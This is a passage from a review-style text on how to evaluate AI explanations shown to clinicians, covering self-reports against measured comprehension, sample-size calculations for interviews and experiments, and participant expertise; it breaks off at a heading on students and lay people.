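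Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, also found agreement, but only at the group level. They asked 39 nurses and physicians to rank the five factors that best indicated each patient's risk of deterioration, and to revise the ranking after seeing each of three kinds of explanation. At the end, participants rated how much each kind had influenced them, from −2 to +2.

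| Explanation | Average number of ranking changes | Self-reported influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| If-then rule | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Counterfactual | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Participants' reported influence and their changes in rankings put the explanations in the same order. Brown and colleagues don't report whether the individuals who felt most influenced also changed their rankings most, and they warn that self-reports may not match objective measures. Self-reporting was unusually easy in this task because participants had just edited their own rankings and only had to remember doing so. It is much harder to notice that a figure such as 34% on the screen has influenced a diagnosis.

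### Liking one explanation and doing better with another

Critics of self-report often cite a non-medical experiment. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), members of the public recruited online judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, gave advice and explained it by showing either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

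Sixty-five people saw two kinds of AI explanation, lists of ingredients and examples of similar plates of food. Most preferred the ingredient lists (63%) and trusted them more (65%). When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates but only 48% with the ingredient lists. A hospital that chose its displays by preference could end up with the one that makes the AI's mistakes harder to catch. A repeat of the experiment gave the same main results.

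In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict the AI's answer (forward simulation) instead of giving their own. Participants were equally accurate with both types of explanation, so this comprehension test did not reveal the 15-point difference in real decisions. They also preferred the explanation that showed similar plates.

| | Predicting the AI's answer (183 people) | Making a decision (65 people) | Deciding while thinking aloud (11 people) |
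|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred similar plates | 62% | 37% | 8 of 11 |
| Trusted similar plates more | 58% | 35% | 9 of 11 |

The people who thought aloud did the decision task but had the same preferences as those who predicted the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. If so, think-aloud studies may overstate how carefully doctors read an AI explanation. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the people who thought aloud were mostly graduate students in a laboratory, while the others were online workers. There was no silent group of similar students, so the cause is unclear. The meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues found that thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance.

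*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 200 people could predict a simulated AI's classifications of wavy lines. A heatmap marked the part of each line that the AI had supposedly used, and the researchers varied its accuracy. Participants then rated the explanations on five items adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Their answers to the five items correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with how well they predicted the AI (at most 0.24). The questionnaire was therefore internally consistent but a poor measure of understanding.

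When the heatmaps were fully correct, the correlations with prediction rose to between 0.28 and 0.43. With the least accurate heatmaps, people did little better than guessing, but 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw correct ones. Clinicians usually can't tell whether an attribution describes the model accurately, so their ratings may be least reliable when the explanations are inaccurate, which is when a hospital most needs a warning.

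Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the rule the AI was using. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 14 described the rule correctly, and 12 of these had predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers. But so had 11 of the 37 who gave a wrong description or none. A correct description was therefore strong evidence of understanding, while a wrong or missing one was only weak evidence against it. The same may be true of interviews, where a doctor who can explain the minus sign beside a normal temperature probably understands it, but one who struggles to explain it may understand it too.

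### Twenty-five of 33, and two of six

Ud Din and colleagues sorted the results of their 51 imaging studies by what each study measured. "Actionability" means that clinicians found the explanation useful for clinical work, and "safety" means that it kept them from accepting wrong AI predictions.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
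| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Actionability | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians in these studies mostly said that they understood the explanations and found them useful, but the explanations rarely protected them from the AI's mistakes. This does not prove that clinicians misjudge themselves. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that self-reports systematically overestimate comprehension and benefit, citing two studies. One of them, the eye-tracking study, compared ratings with gaze and did not test comprehension. The evidence that clinicians overrate their comprehension therefore comes mainly from the other, Wysocki and colleagues' study of eye scans, which had 27 participants.

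The table can't fill the gap, because its rows mostly describe different studies, with different explanations and tasks. Only two of the six safety studies also measured understandability explicitly. In the breast imaging study by Rezaeian and colleagues, the two results agreed, with the most detailed display doing worse on both. In the other, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time. Both positive safety results came from formats designed to make clinicians compare possibilities, so they are weak evidence about ordinary heatmaps. With only six studies, the true share of positive results could be anywhere from 4% to 78%, assuming they were a random sample.

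Even if one study had measured everything, group totals would not show whether individuals misjudged themselves. Suppose 10 doctors see the sepsis display with a wrong prediction. Seven say they understand the display, and four follow the prediction. If all four are among the seven, those four doctors' ratings were misleading. The totals would be the same if the three doctors who said they didn't understand the display all followed the prediction, along with one of the seven. In that case, the ratings would be a good guide to who needed help.

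### What reports are good for

Defenders of interviews and think-aloud studies can accept most of this evidence, because it mainly concerns ratings. They can also point out that only clinicians can answer some questions about themselves. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers of a system that estimates the risk of cerebral palsy showed clinicians a prediction without an explanation to find out what they would ask for. The developers had assumed that clinicians wanted technical details of how the AI worked, but the clinicians wanted to compare its output with their own assessment, which an accuracy score would not have revealed. The developers therefore considered marking the video clips that showed a higher risk so that clinicians could watch them again.

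Clinicians' reports can also help explain results. In the prescribing study, the doses showed that explanations added nothing, and the doctors' comments about implausible factors suggested why. Nagendran and colleagues are among the strongest critics of ratings, but they recommend interviews and think-aloud studies to learn how physicians reach their decisions.

To rate an explanation's usefulness, a doctor has to look back over several patients and guess what would have happened without it, whereas a doctor thinking aloud only has to say what is on her mind. One participant in Buçinca's study judged that a cake was high in fat before looking at the AI's recommendation, then used it to confirm her answer. The order of her remarks is good evidence that the AI didn't supply the answer, and she didn't have to analyse her own reasoning to provide that evidence.

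But some claims in the same recordings deserve less weight. Many participants said that the similar plates made mistakes easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when these plates came with it. Researchers should treat a statement such as "I'd notice if it were wrong" as a prediction, whereas a remark made during the task is evidence of what the participant was thinking.

This defence does not justify using ratings as evidence that clinicians understand an explanation or benefit from it. In the studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, researchers measured usefulness mainly by asking participants to rate it. Ud Din and colleagues found that 21 of the 51 studies they reviewed collected opinions or expert checks without measuring whether diagnoses changed.

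### Results that would settle the dispute

To test whether survey ratings track understanding, the same clinicians would have to rate several displays and answer questions with correct answers about each. If the better-rated displays also produced better scores, developers could use ratings to choose between designs, even if every clinician overestimated their own understanding. The comparison should include some inaccurate explanations, because ratings of those were unreliable in Baer's experiment. If clinicians rated them as highly as the accurate ones, ratings would show only whether clinicians like a display.

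Interviewers could check clinicians' stated reasons for using explanations against usage records. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study in HIV care, one clinician expected to open an explanation only when the AI's view of a patient's risk differed from their own. A hospital could ask clinicians for their own estimate first, then record who opens the explanation. If they opened it in 40% of disagreements and 5% of agreements, the records would support the clinician's account. If the figure were 15% for both, developers should stop designing around that account.

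Thinking aloud may change clinicians' decisions, and transcripts may miss the AI's influence. Researchers could test the first possibility by randomly assigning clinicians to think aloud or work in silence on the same patients, then comparing their doses, errors and preferences. They could test the second by comparing the doses of clinicians who saw the advice but never mentioned it with those of clinicians who never saw it. If the doses matched, silence about the advice would be fair evidence that it had no effect. If the doses of those who saw it were closer to the advice, researchers could not conclude from their silence that they had ignored the AI, though the misreadings in the transcripts would still be real.

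A focus group's conclusion should predict what its members do later. Clinicians could each write down their interpretation of the sepsis display, agree on an interpretation as a group, and treat a simulated patient alone a week later. If their treatment followed the group's interpretation more often than their own first one, the discussion would have revealed something that private questions could not. If they went back to their first interpretations, they had probably agreed with the group out of politeness.

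Researchers need to check decision tests before using them to judge the other methods. They could give clinicians simulated cases and then follow the same people on the ward, where the display appears for only some patients, chosen at random. Simulated cases would be a sound standard if the clinicians who accepted wrong advice in the simulation also accepted wrong advice on the ward. Otherwise, a mismatch between a doctor's report and her simulated decisions would not prove that the report was wrong.

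## How many participants does each method need?

The number of participants a study needs depends on what the researchers want to know. A study of ten oncologists in Madrid showed that doctors could misunderstand a relapse score, but it was too small to estimate what share of oncologists would. Five people may reveal a display's most common problems, while comparing two displays fairly can take more than 100.

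### Finding a misreading at least once

Suppose a share p of all doctors would misread the +12 beside lactate. The chance that one randomly chosen doctor reads it correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that n doctors all do is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The popular advice to test software with five people comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the share of problems that n people will find if each problem affects a proportion p of users. Nielsen and Landauer (1993) estimated in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* that a single user runs into 31% of a product's problems on average. If every problem affects 31% of users, five people will find 1 − 0.69⁵ of them, or 84%. If every problem affects 10% of users, five people will find only 41%, and it takes 18 people to find 85%.

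| Share of doctors who would make the mistake | Chance of seeing it with 5 doctors | With 15 | With 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |

Small studies can miss rare mistakes that could be dangerous. In the German heart failure interviews, one of the 15 clinicians mistook a table of hypothetical blood values for treatment advice. If one in 15 clinicians overall would make that mistake, a second study of 15 would have a 36% chance of missing it.

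Nielsen later recommended testing five people, fixing what they struggled with, and then testing five more. Three rounds of this are a good way to use 15 volunteers early in design. Later participants can find problems that earlier ones were too confused to reach, and they show whether the fixes worked.

### Silent mistakes and uneven problems

The formula works only if researchers notice every mistake. Suppose 30% of doctors misread the +12, but only half of those say anything in a think-aloud session that reveals it. The formula should then use 15%, and the chance that five doctors reveal the misreading falls from 83% to 56%. With 12 doctors, the chance rises to 86%. Asking each doctor a direct question about lactate after the last patient could have much the same effect without recruiting more doctors.

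Problems also differ in how many people they affect. Suppose half of a display's problems affect 52% of doctors and the other half affect 10%. The average is still 31%, but five doctors will find 97% of the common problems and 41% of the rare ones. That is 69% overall, compared with 84% if every problem affected 31% of doctors.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar objection in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), its advice to manufacturers on testing whether people can use a device safely. People's chances of running into a problem vary with their knowledge, experience and surroundings, and nobody knows them before the test. The FDA adds that researchers need more participants when a problem is subtle or the users are highly skilled, and both conditions apply to intensive care doctors reading a SHAP chart.

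The FDA relies instead on an experiment by Faulkner (2003), who tested one piece of software on 60 people with varying experience of computers. Faulkner compared 100 samples of each size to see what share of the known problems each found. Samples of five found 86% on average, close to the formula's 84%, but the worst found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample size to 30 added only two points to the average.

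These figures may be too optimistic for AI explanations. A doctor who misreads an attribution carries on, so an observer is less likely to notice the problem than when someone gets stuck looking for a button.

### The FDA's minimum of 15

Before a device goes on sale, its manufacturer may have to run a validation test, in which typical users carry out realistic tasks with the finished product. The FDA says these tests should generally include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways that are likely to affect how they use it. For the sepsis display, this would probably mean 15 doctors and 15 nurses. The FDA doesn't accept thinking aloud in validation tests, because people don't normally do it when they use a device, so a company can't reuse its think-aloud sessions as validation evidence.

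The FDA revised its human factors guidance on August 3, 2026. Research Collective, a consultancy, lists the changes as updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of a model report. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers must still test representative users from each distinct group, so the minimum of 15 participants appears to stand.

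Improving a model doesn't always require a new human factors test. An FDA briefing for manufacturers, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), gives the example of software that finds lesions in the gut. If the company improves the algorithm without changing the screen, it only needs to submit a conclusion and a short summary. Adding a SHAP chart would change the screen, so the company would have to consider whether the chart affects any task where a mistake could seriously harm a patient.

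A test with 15 participants has a 95% chance of revealing a mistake that at least 18% of users would make, but nearly a 50% chance of missing one that 5% would make. A manufacturer that reports "no errors among 15 doctors" has therefore not shown that errors are rare. If hundreds of hospitals use the display, a misreading that affects one doctor in 20 will happen every day. The FDA describes validation as mainly a qualitative exercise, meant to find the causes of errors rather than measure how often they happen.

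### When interviews stop producing new themes

Interviewers often stop when further interviews add no new themes, a point called saturation. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tested how soon this happens. They used 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria about sexual behaviour, and labelled the transcripts in batches of six. The first six Ghanaian interviews produced 73% of the labels they eventually drew from all 30, and the first 12 produced 92%.

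*Sample Sizes for Saturation in Qualitative Research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) reviewed 23 articles that tested saturation and found that researchers generally reached it after 9 to 17 interviews or 4 to 8 focus groups. Most of these studies had a narrow topic and participants who were fairly similar to one another.

In *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?*, Guest, Namey and McKenna (2017) reanalysed the 40 focus groups from the Durham experiment. Two or three groups produced more than 80% of the themes, and three to six produced 90%. Three were enough to find all the most common themes.

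Four to eight focus groups of six to eight people would require 24 to 64 clinicians, which few hospitals could spare. The studies of AI explanations used fewer groups: three in Pittsburgh, two for the ventilator display and one in Zurich. The Pittsburgh and ventilator studies each had all their nurses in one group.

Interview studies that mix professions can also have too few people from each. The Australian team's 14 interviews fall within the usual range, but the seven with doctors and the seven with nurses each fall below it. If doctors and nurses use alerts differently, seven interviews may not cover the variety of views in either group.

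Finding an issue also takes fewer interviews than understanding it. In *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (2017), Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi analysed 25 interviews with patients in HIV care. Nine were enough to identify the range of issues, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand them fully. In one interview, a doctor might say that they distrust the minus sign beside a normal temperature. Researchers would need several more interviews to learn whether doctors distrust it because they think septic patients can have normal temperatures, because they suspect a software error, or because nobody explained the reference group.

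Saturation is a poor guide to rare misreadings. Twelve interviews have a 72% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 10% of doctors. Francis and colleagues (2010), in *What Is an Adequate Sample Size?*, proposed conducting at least ten interviews and stopping after three in a row add nothing new. If 10% of doctors hold a particular misreading and the first ten interviews have not revealed it, the next three will also miss it 73% of the time, so interviewers who follow the rule correctly could still report saturation.

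### The objection to saturation

Braun and Clarke, who developed one of the most widely used forms of thematic analysis, reject saturation as a way to justify its sample sizes. In *To Saturate or Not to Saturate?* (2021), they argue that researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them in the transcripts. A new reading can therefore always produce another theme, and on this view "no new themes emerged" mostly describes when the researchers stopped interpreting.

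The two Dutch papers on clinicians' needs support this. In the second analysis, the team reread the same transcripts and organised its findings differently without new interviews, so the number of interviews could not have been what limited the first.

The objection is much weaker for a list of misreadings. In the German interviews, six clinicians at first mistook the rows of a table for a patient's readings over time. Researchers with different theories would agree that this was wrong, and a seventh clinician making the same mistake would add nothing to the list. Saturation makes much more sense when researchers have decided beforehand what counts as a finding than when they want to interpret what trust in a machine means to a nurse.

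Braun and Clarke suggest that researchers propose a provisional range and settle the final number during the study, when they can judge how rich the data are. Malterud and colleagues (2016) argue in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* that a study needs fewer participants if its aim is narrow, the participants have experience that bears directly on it, and the interviews go well. Eight nurses who use a sepsis alert on every shift may therefore teach an interviewer more than 20 nurses who have only seen a picture of it.

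This advice is sensible, but outsiders can't easily check whether researchers have followed it. A team that stopped because it ran out of money can still describe its data as rich. With a stopping rule, readers can at least see when the last new finding appeared. In studies of AI explanations, interviewers could publish a list of clinicians' misreadings and the interview in which each first came up. If three misreadings first appeared in the last two interviews, the study probably missed others.

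### Estimating a share or an average

Seven of the 10 Madrid oncologists said that the explanation confused or misled them. To see what this implies about oncologists in general, researchers can calculate a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true share. The Wilson interval suits small samples:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share (0.7), n is the number of people (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the explanation might confuse a minority of oncologists or a large majority.

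The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 42% to 98%, but it fails when everyone agrees. If all 10 oncologists had been confused, it would have given a range from 100% to 100%, showing no uncertainty despite the small sample. The Wilson interval would have run from 72% to 100%.

Both formulas assume random sampling, but the oncologists were volunteers from one department, and colleagues may share opinions and habits. The interval is therefore too narrow for conclusions about other hospitals. The uncertainty about that department alone would be smaller, because 10 of the 20 invited oncologists took part.

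Researchers who want to know a share to within about 10 percentage points need roughly 96 people:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

Getting within five points takes four times as many.

Averages from very small groups can produce impossible results. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, the five clinicians gave one item about the SHAP explanations a mean of 4.60 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The usual interval for a mean is

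4.60 ± 2.776 × 0.55/√5

which runs from 3.92 to 5.28, although nobody can give a rating above 5. The 2.776 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation calculated from five people. The calculation treats ratings as roughly bell-shaped, and three 5s and two 4s are not. Listing those five answers would have been more informative than the mean and the standard deviation.

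The 4.60 is also likely to be an overestimate because it was the highest of seven uncertain averages. The lowest, 3.60, was for how easy the SHAP summary plot was to interpret. Its interval runs from about 2.5 to 4.7, so we can't tell from this panel whether clinicians in general would find the plot confusing or clear.

The same five people's comments were more useful. Two said that the plot needed more explanation, and an endocrinologist warned that clinicians without training in data science might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect, which is close to the mistake about lactate. That warning is a good hypothesis to test on 100 doctors.

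### Comparing two displays

Researchers who compare two displays have to plan for the difference they want to detect. They usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, the study will find it statistically significant four times out of five. When different people see each display, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the averages, divided by the standard deviation. For half a standard deviation this gives 63, and an exact calculation gives 64. If clinicians' ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, a study with 64 clinicians per display could probably detect a difference of 0.4 points. Detecting half that difference would take about 250 per display, because n grows with the square of 1/d.

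If each clinician rates both displays, 34 people are enough. This design needs fewer people because it compares each clinician with themselves, which removes the noise caused by some clinicians giving high ratings to everything. The figure of 34 assumes that the two ratings from the same person correlate at 0.5. If the correlation were 0.2, the study would need about 53 people, and if it were 0.8, about 15. The researchers should also vary the order of the displays.

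Showing every doctor both displays works for comparing preferences but is risky for testing understanding. A doctor who learns from one display that lactate is only a marker will still know it when she sees the other. Suppose 60% of doctors misread the current sepsis display and the developers hope a new one would cut this to 40%. If each doctor sees one display and answers one question, the study needs 97 doctors per display.

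Many studies of explanations are too small to find a moderate effect. For example, a survey in which about 23 clinicians rated a model's output with and without an explanation had roughly a 60% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

Even with 457 clinicians, the vignette study left it unclear whether explanations helped when the model was biased. Halving the width of its confidence interval would take about 1,800 clinicians.

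### A hundred answers from ten clinicians

Researchers can collect more answers without finding more people, by giving each clinician several cases. Ten clinicians who rate 10 cases each produce 100 ratings, but a clinician who is generous about one case is likely to be generous about the next. If ratings by the same person correlate at 0.2, the effective number of independent ratings is

100 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 36

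Adding cases soon stops helping, whereas adding people does not.

| Clinicians | Cases each | Ratings | Worth this many independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 42 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 56 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 83 |

If ratings by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.2, ten clinicians can never provide more information than 50 independent ratings, however many cases they rate. The nine laboratory staff who judged explanations of 18 blood cell images gave 162 answers, but by this calculation those were equivalent to only about 37 independent ones. Analyzing them as 162 independent answers would make the confidence interval much too narrow.

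The cases are also a sample. If 10 clinicians all rate the same 10 cases, some cases will be easy for everyone, so different clinicians' ratings of the same case will be correlated. If that correlation is also 0.2, then for conclusions about other patients as well as other clinicians, the 100 ratings give only as much information as about 22 independent ones. At the same correlation, the three scans that the AI misgraded could not have given more information than 15 independent readings, however many neurosurgeons read them.

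Researchers can use a mixed-effects model to estimate how much the answers vary between clinicians and between cases. But the model can't make up for too little variety in the study. To learn how doctors respond to wrong advice, researchers need more examples of wrong advice as well as more doctors.

### What researchers do in practice

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that the purely qualitative studies in their review had between two and 21 participants. Twenty-one is above the usual number for saturation, but two clinicians can show only that a problem exists. The quantitative studies had between three and 223 participants, and about half (21 of 41) had 16 or fewer. Only six of these smaller studies reported their sample size as a limitation.

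Small samples are a bigger problem for quantitative studies than for interviews. A team that interviews 16 clinicians has a reasonable chance of hearing the most common objections to a display. If it instead splits them into two groups of eight and compares average ratings, it will detect a difference of half a standard deviation less than one time in five.

In medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues found a median of 10 clinicians per study, and 33 of the 51 studies had 10 or fewer. The mean was 16.9, but it falls to about 15 without the largest study, whose 118 participants were non-experts. That study was also the only one whose researchers had calculated the necessary sample size in advance. Teams that skip this step often recruit whoever is available and learn afterwards that their study could not have answered the question.

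### Is a small study a biased one?

Ud Din and colleagues also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its methods led to a wrong result. They started with a standard checklist and then adjusted the rating for size. Studies with fewer than 10 clinicians counted as high risk however well the researchers had run them, and those with 10 to 19 counted as moderate risk. From 20 upwards, size made no difference. After the adjustment, 31 studies came out as high risk, 13 as moderate and eight as low. (These add up to 52, one more than the number of studies.)

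They admit that the thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary" and borrow them from other fields. The figure of 10 comes from research on how many experts should check the items in a questionnaire. They also cite the finding by Guest, Bunce and Johnson that about 12 interviews are enough for saturation. Having thresholds is reasonable, since a review should not present one radiologist's enthusiasm as the view of the profession.

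The rule is based on a confusion between bias and imprecision. A small study of ratings gives an imprecise estimate, but one that is as likely to be too low as too high. Small studies do mislead readers when researchers publish mainly the significant results, which tend to be exaggerated in small samples. This justifies caution about small quantitative studies as a group.

A small sample is a poor reason to mark down interviews. The radiologists' objection to heatmaps in the dementia study would be no more valid if 20 people had made it, although more people might have raised other objections. That study had only six participants, so it is at high risk of bias under the rule, however good its interviews were. An interview study with nine similar clinicians would also be at high risk, although Hennink and Kaiser found that nine can be enough for saturation.

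Only three studies in the review were purely qualitative, so the rule did little harm there. It would do more harm in a field where most studies rely on interviews.

The rule is too lenient for experiments. A study in which 20 clinicians each rate two displays has only slightly more than an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Splitting them into two groups of 10 lowers that chance to below one in five. The rule is also based on the number of clinicians, not the number of cases. The neurosurgery study, with 35 participants, rated as low risk. That is fair for its main result on accuracy, but its evidence about wrong advice came from only three scans.

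Reviewers could replace the single threshold with a judgment for each kind of claim. For a rating or an accuracy figure, they could check how wide the confidence interval is and whether the researchers accounted for repeated answers from the same person. For an interview study, they could ask how many kinds of user the researchers spoke to and whether new objections were still coming up in the last interviews. Nine interviews with intensive care nurses may be enough for a display that only such nurses will see, but they reveal little about how junior doctors would interpret it.

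## Which participants can stand for the clinicians who will use the system?

Researchers often recruit whichever clinicians they can get, so they need to work out whose behaviour their results describe. Forty intensive care consultants would be a larger sample than most studies of AI explanations have, but they couldn't show how a newly qualified doctor reads a sepsis display.

### Three kinds of expertise

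Clinicians can be experts in a task, a specialty or AI. Task expertise is skill at the decision the system supports, such as recognising sepsis in a patient who is getting worse. Specialty expertise comes from training in a branch of medicine. AI expertise includes knowing that an attribution describes the model, not the patient's illness. A senior dermatologist who last treated sepsis 20 years ago is a specialist but no longer an expert in the task, while a junior doctor in an emergency department may see sepsis every week. A data scientist may know what the +12 beside lactate means but not whether a normal temperature should reassure a clinician.

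Even specialists working in their own field can be new to a task. The participants in the fetal ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues were as well qualified as anyone to estimate a fetus's age, but sonographers normally do this by measuring structures such as the head and comparing the results with a growth chart. In the experiment, they had to judge age by eye, which nobody trains to do. Their average error without help was more than twice the model's 9.4 days, so they had good reason to defer to the model. Clinicians might defer less on a decision they make every day.

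Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues separate knowledge gained through formal education from knowledge gained through practice. Of the 82 studies they reviewed, 75 involved people with formal medical knowledge, including students and residents, and 56 involved people with substantial practical experience. The first number is high partly because they had excluded 18 studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged breast cancer predictions.

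The 82 studies had 116 groups of participants. Only nine groups were known to have both medical and AI knowledge, and for most groups the researchers did not report AI knowledge. This makes misreadings hard to interpret. If half the doctors in a study misread the +12, a developer needs to know whether they had seen a SHAP chart before. A short tutorial might be enough for doctors who hadn't, but if experienced users make the same mistake, the display probably needs to change.

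### Does experience help?

AI support improves clinicians' decisions in some studies and not in others, often for unclear reasons, according to a review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians' experience is an obvious possible explanation, but few researchers have examined it. In the 2025 review, 25 studies had participants with different levels of experience, but only nine analysed its effect.

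Four of those nine measured how well people did the task, and their results conflict. In one, residents seem to have done better than specialists without the AI explanation. In another, senior doctors did better than junior ones, and a third found no significant difference. In the fourth, adding explanations to the AI's advice helped the most experienced participants most, while performance fell most among the least experienced. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that less experienced participants may have tried harder because they used the studies to test their own skills.

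Three of the results are about who does the task better, and only the fourth is about who benefits from an explanation, so they conflict less than they seem to. Senior doctors could well be better at diagnosis than junior ones and still gain less from a heatmap.

### Radiologists and other doctors

To find out who benefits from explained advice, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine for *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. The internal and emergency doctors often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in it. Each participant diagnosed eight patients and saw a suggested diagnosis for each. For half the patients, arrows on the X-ray marked the area that had led to the suggestion. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI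 and others that it came from a radiologist, but a senior radiologist on the team had prepared all of it.

In the six cases that the researchers could analyse, the arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the internal and emergency doctors (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). These results do not show that explanations help only non-specialists. The two gains differ by just over two points, and judging by the published p-values, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if the arrows helped both groups equally. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were right in about 95% of cases with the arrows and the AI label. In the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them too.

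The researchers counted participants as accurate if they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, which was always correct. The arrows may have helped the non-radiologists see the disease, or only made the advice more persuasive. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors in their earlier experiment, which used the same cases, often failed to reject wrong advice.

The radiologists also rated their own knowledge of AI higher than the other doctors rated theirs, and participants who gave themselves higher ratings tended to be more accurate. A difference between specialties may therefore partly reflect a difference in AI knowledge, and researchers can separate the two only if they ask about both.

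### Optometrists with an AI that is sometimes wrong

In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on clinicians outside the specialty, and some of the AI's advice was wrong. The 87 participants were optometrists, who provide primary eye care and decide which patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, need to see a specialist urgently. The optometrists chose correctly in 51% of cases alone and 60% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 80%.

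Explanations did not improve accuracy, though both kinds brought the optometrists' answers closer to the AI's. One kind listed the three inputs that counted most, without showing how much each counted, and it made optometrists more likely to follow wrong advice. The other was a scorecard that showed how many points each input contributed.

Explanations may well have made clinicians more likely to agree with the AI in both studies. In the X-ray experiment, the AI was always correct, so the explanations appeared to help. In the glaucoma study, the AI was wrong in one case out of five, and the benefit disappeared. The tasks and explanations also differed, so this isn't certain, but it is a good reason not to conclude that non-specialists benefit from explanations in general.

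Optometrists were the right people to recruit because they decide whether to refer patients to glaucoma specialists, which is the decision the system supports. Specialists would have been easier to defend as experts, but they don't make this decision.

It is harder to be sure that everyone who took part online was an optometrist. A 2024 preprint of the same study, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, describes recruitment through a professional academy and mailing lists. To keep out impostors, the researchers required participants to answer a multiple-choice question correctly within three attempts. If the question had four options, someone who guessed a different one each time would have a three in four chance of getting in. The researchers also removed people who typically answered in under five seconds or gave the same answer for every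 case, which catches careless participants but not a careful impostor.

### Experienced neurologists who did worse

Gambetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues (2024), in which neurology clinicians received recommendations from a decision support system with one of several kinds of explanation, or none. The clinicians found decision trees the most explainable. More experience in neurology and higher ratings of explainability were associated with worse performance.

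This doesn't prove that experience is harmful, because researchers can't randomly assign people 20 years of practice. Experienced neurologists may have overruled correct advice or remembered less of the textbook knowledge that the questions tested. Clinicians may also have accepted wrong advice because its explanation seemed clear. Each of these problems would need a different remedy.

The finding is still a reason not to test only residents, who are usually the easiest doctors to recruit, because a study of residents alone could not have found the pattern. However, Gambetti and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of 16 spine surgeons and radiologists that points the other way. Showing the evidence for competing diagnoses helped experienced clinicians the most, while less experienced ones found it more mentally demanding. The effect of experience probably depends on the explanation and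 the task, so researchers can't correct for it with a general rule.

### Ten people with ten different reactions

Even participants with the right job title may not represent the clinicians who will use the system, because individuals can respond differently to explanations. In the fetal ultrasound study, the average error fell by 1.4 days when participants saw explanations, but individual changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Six participants improved and four did worse.

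| Participants | Average change in error with explanations |
|---|---|
| The three who gained most | 6.7 days better |
| All ten | 1.4 days better |
| The three who lost most | 3.4 days worse |

With only three participants, a researcher could have reported a clear success or a clear failure, depending on who was available.

Participants also differed in how they used the model. Two gave an estimate within the model's range for every image, with and without explanations. Another agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the explanations and 98% afterwards. A fourth agreed on 97% before and 69% afterwards, and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

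From what they knew beforehand, Nicolson and colleagues could not predict who would benefit, though with ten people they could easily have missed a link. If larger studies also find no predictor, balancing juniors and seniors won't make a small sample representative. Researchers will need more people, and they should publish each person's result as well as the average, as this team did.

### Students and lay people

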